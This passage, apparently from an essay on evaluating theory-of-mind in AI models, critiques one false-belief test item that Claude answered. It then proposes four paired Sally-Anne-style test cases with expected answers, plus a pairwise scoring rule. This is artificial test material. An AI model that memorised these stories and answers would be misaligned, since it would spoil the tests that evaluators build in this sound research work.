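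In one of the stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, but the expected answer is that he will see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back. The expected answer is debatable, because Adu may walk straight to the chest before he looks around. A better question would be where Adu thinks the flower is once he has looked around the room. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

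### Four cases for a sound test

The following cases test for errors that the usual stories don't reveal. Each case is paired with a version that differs in one detail that changes at least one answer. The tester should ask about perception, belief and action in separate conversations, and write new stories instead of reusing published ones.

1. **A secret watcher.** Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, so Anne wrongly expects her to look in the basket. In the twin, Anne notices Sally and expects her to look in the box. This exposes a system that assumes people always see each other. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) includes scenes of this kind, in which A can see B but B can't see A. A baseline system asked about B's point of view just copied the direction from A's.

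2. **A lost message.** Anne moves the marble while Sally is out and texts her the new location, but the text never arrives. Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, while Anne, who trusts the network, thinks Sally knows about the box. In the twin, the text arrives and Sally's reply gets lost. Sally now knows, but she can't be sure that Anne knows she does. The first story exposes a system that treats sending a message as receiving it. The second exposes one that treats a delivered message as common knowledge.

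3. **An unfamiliar barrier.** The system first examines a sheet of some new material and finds that it can see through it from close up. Sally then stands right behind the sheet while Anne moves the marble. In the twin, the sheet looks the same from a distance but turns out to be opaque. Sally saw the move only in the first story. As in the experiment with apes, nothing in the final scene gives the answer away. This exposes a system that relies on familiar cues, such as the word "behind", instead of working out what is visible. In a written version, the story should describe the experience ("you could count your fingers through it") and avoid the word "transparent".

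4. **An agent with other senses.** Anne moves the marble in the dark. Bob is in the room and hears nothing, and beside him is a robot whose depth camera works without light. The robot knows that the marble is in the box, and Bob thinks it is in the basket. In the twin, the light is on and both know. This exposes a system that gives every agent human senses, or that gives everyone in the room the same view. Chan and colleagues' six senses are all human ones, so a high score on their test would not rule out this error.

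A system should get credit for a pair of stories only if it answers correctly for both. If each story has one question with two possible answers, a system that guesses at random will get a given pair right a quarter of the time and all four pairs right once in 256 attempts. A system that gives the same answer for both stories in a pair will never get credit when the correct answers differ.
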